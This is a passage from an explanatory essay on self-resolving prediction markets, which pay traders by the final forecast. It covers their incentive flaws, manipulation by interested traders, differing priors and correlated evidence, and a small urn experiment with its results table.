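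Traders also have to wait until the market ends to get paid. The sponsor could pay them sooner by scoring each trader against the one k places later, but if k is even, traders can profit without knowing anything by alternating between 1% and 99%. Each trader then moves the forecast across almost the whole range and is scored against someone who reported the same number. With b at 100, each earns about $450. This trick fails when everyone is scored against the same final forecast, because the traders who moved the forecast away from it lose as much as the others gain.

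A sponsor who trusts k people can skip the random stop and let them report last. If traders expect those people to be honest and to have independent evidence, the traders should be honest too. The sponsor would need six trusted experts, or possibly 45. Finding them is harder than finding one judge, but none of them has to know the answer.

### Repeating the same number

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all traders expect the final forecast to be 50% whatever anyone reports, each does best by reporting 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this equilibrium unattractive because traders are paid only for changes to the forecast, so they earn nothing. This is an advantage over simple payments for matching, which are highest when everyone reports the same thing.

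The exception is the first trader. Suppose she reports 99% and every later trader reports 99% too, whatever the others report. She earns about $64, and the rest earn nothing. Honest traders would share at most $69.3, so a group that agreed to divide the money would lose very little by skipping the research. One person who controlled all the accounts would have even less reason to do the research.

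In another equilibrium, everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, so someone who believes 70% reports 30%. This pays the same as honest reporting, but strangers are very unlikely to coordinate on it.

### Traders who care about the answer

The proof assumes that traders care only about what the market pays them. Suppose a market is forecasting whether a congestion charge would cut traffic, and a council will use the final forecast to decide whether to reconsider the charge. A car park owner would gain $1,000 for each percentage point the forecast falls. She has seen evidence for "yes", the market stands at 50%, and k is 45.

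If she claims to have seen "no", the lie costs her about $25 on average, allowing for the 27% chance that she will get the flat fee anyway. The lie lowers the average final forecast by about 2.3 percentage points, mainly because the market might stop soon after her report. That drop is worth $2,300 to her, so she lies. In a market of this size, anyone with more than about $1,100 at stake in the same way would also lie.

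Traders who correct a manipulated price in an ordinary market are paid according to the eventual outcome, but in a self-resolving market they profit only if the final trader agrees with them. Suppose 10 of the 100 traders work for the car park and have spread their reports evenly. There is then a 10% chance that one of them reports last and sets the final forecast. That is still better than settling on the price at a known closing time, when a single trader can be certain of setting it.

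The danger is greater if one person can report many times. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered using self-resolving markets on a platform that might not verify identities. They note that the operator could then count only the last k trades, which may all come from the same trader. That trader could move the forecast from 50% to 1% and repeat that number from other accounts until the market stopped. Repeating it costs nothing, and each repetition is another chance for the market to stop. If nobody else reported in between, she would earn about $64 on the first report and collect the flat fee on the last 45.

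Verifying identities would prevent this, but it wouldn't deter the car park owner from telling a single lie. The sponsor can restore some of the missing protection with a random check if establishing the true answer is possible but expensive. Suppose the sponsor checks the answer with 5% probability and multiplies the payoffs by 20 when that happens. Otherwise, the final forecast settles the market. A trader who finds the forecast at 90%, and knows that it should be 50%, expects to gain $51 from the chance of a check. If the others return the forecast to 90%, she expects to lose only $35 from the other 95% of cases, so she still expects to profit from correcting the error alone. This wouldn't work for the car park owner's question, because nobody can check the answer.

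### When traders start from different beliefs

Brown and McCormick wanted to use these markets to judge arguments on a platform where people would bet on claims and on whether one claim is relevant to another. No event will ever settle whether an argument is relevant. Brown and McCormick call the mechanism the clearest approach they have seen that might solve this problem, but they doubt its assumptions would hold.

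They worry most about the assumption that traders share a common prior. Suppose half the traders start from 80% and half from 20%, each group thinks the other is foolish, and no further evidence will arrive. A trader who believes 80% finds the market at 50%. If the market were going to settle on the actual outcome, she would move the forecast to 80% and expect to make $19. In a self-resolving market, the final trader is equally likely to report 80% or 20%, so the same move would lose her $22 on average, and she does best to leave the forecast at 50%.

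Brown and McCormick conclude that the mechanism is generally not truthful when priors differ. They suggest that the result might resemble a vote by token holders, and propose settling the market only if the last k forecasts are close together. That would avoid paying people according to which group the last trader came from, but it would leave the most disputed questions unsettled. They also ask how far apart priors can be before traders gain by misreporting their beliefs, which matters in practice because no two real traders will have exactly the same prior.

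### Copied evidence and cautious traders

The proof also requires traders' signals to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption to guarantee that traders reveal what they know immediately. But the assumption matters more in a self-resolving market, where only later evidence can expose a lie.

Suppose 45 people report after a trader, but they all rely on the same newspaper article, so they have only one signal between them. If the market stands at 84.5% and the trader saw "yes", she expects to earn $3.1 by reporting "yes" and $4.0 by reporting "no". The sponsor would think the market had 45 safeguards when it had only one. If the article is wrong, the final forecast will probably be wrong too, and traders who anticipated the article will make money from those who had better information.

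A trader's information can be lost if she is risk-averse. She may move the forecast only to 60% when she believes 70%. Later traders who assume everyone is risk-neutral can't infer her signal from 60%, because neither possible signal would lead a risk-neutral trader to that forecast, and the model allows them to ignore it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave risk aversion and the cost of gathering evidence to future research.

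A forecast may also be a poor way to pass on evidence, as with the two detectives who could have solved the murder by saying whom they had ruled out. Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a self-resolving market. They show that such a market, using play money, can reach an equilibrium in which experts tell each other directly what they know, so nobody has to infer it from a forecast. Their result is theoretical, though, and a chat would also make it easier for traders to agree on a false answer. Hossain and colleagues go further and settle the market on the evidence itself rather than on the last forecast.

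### Ten urns and six traders

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested the closing-price version in July 2017 with four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the chance of drawing a black ball from the same imaginary urn.

Once a minute, participants saw the colour of a ball drawn at random from the urn. After the fifth draw, the markets stayed open for another 60 to 120 seconds, but participants didn't know when they would close. Points depended on the actual share of black balls in the ordinary market and on the closing price in the self-resolving market. Each person started with £10 and gained or lost £1 for every 100 points.

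| Round | Black balls in the urn | Closing price, ordinary market | Closing price, self-resolving market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 21.5% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 22% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 39% | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| 7 | 66% | 88.2% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 75% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| 9 | 28% | 72.3% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

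The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Most of the difference comes from round 9, when the ordinary market's forecast was far off. Without that round, the figures are about 0.013 and 0.014.

For comparison, three traders who pooled their 15 draws and reported the share of black balls would have had an average squared error of about 0.010. One trader who used only her own five draws would have averaged about 0.029. The self-resolving markets therefore came close to using all the available information, which would have been unlikely if traders had ignored the draws and tried to guess each other's whims.

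Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that 20 markets are too few for statistical conclusions. They present the experiment as evidence that self-resolving markets can produce sensible prices, and it does show that, but under very favourable conditions. The draws were the only information anyone had, so participants had nothing else to coordinate on. Participants in the self-resolving market were also told that its price represented the market's judgment "in light of the samples", which may have encouraged them to follow the draws.

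The same six people also traded in both kinds of market and may have carried habits from one to the other. In interviews two days later, four of them clearly understood how the payments differed. One said it wasn't clear what else they could do but follow the draws and assume that the others were doing the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had hoped people would think this way. But nobody in the experiment had a reason to manipulate the price, as someone trying to help a political campaign would, and the researchers single out manipulation for later study. They suspect that even a slight sign of it might destroy traders' confidence that others are answering the question.

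### Other tests

Larger markets gave similar results. Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, compared three ways of paying traders without using the outcome. All three produced forecasts almost as accurate as those of a market that paid on the outcome, and prices and trading volumes were similar until the last hours. Those hours deserve the most attention because traders can then do the most to move the closing price and have the least time to correct one another.

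Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets: A Comparative Study* follows up the urn experiment and also suggests that self-resolving markets could match the accuracy of ordinary ones.

One apparent success should not count as evidence that these markets work. In a study published in 2019, researchers ran a market on whether earlier findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. Lehmann points out that the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so they had the usual incentive to forecast the results.

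None of these studies tested the newer mechanism with the random stop and flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step, but nobody appears to have published one. The urn experiment is a poor substitute because it scored every trader, including the last, against the closing price. It also had only three traders in each market, so no trader could have had six others report after her.
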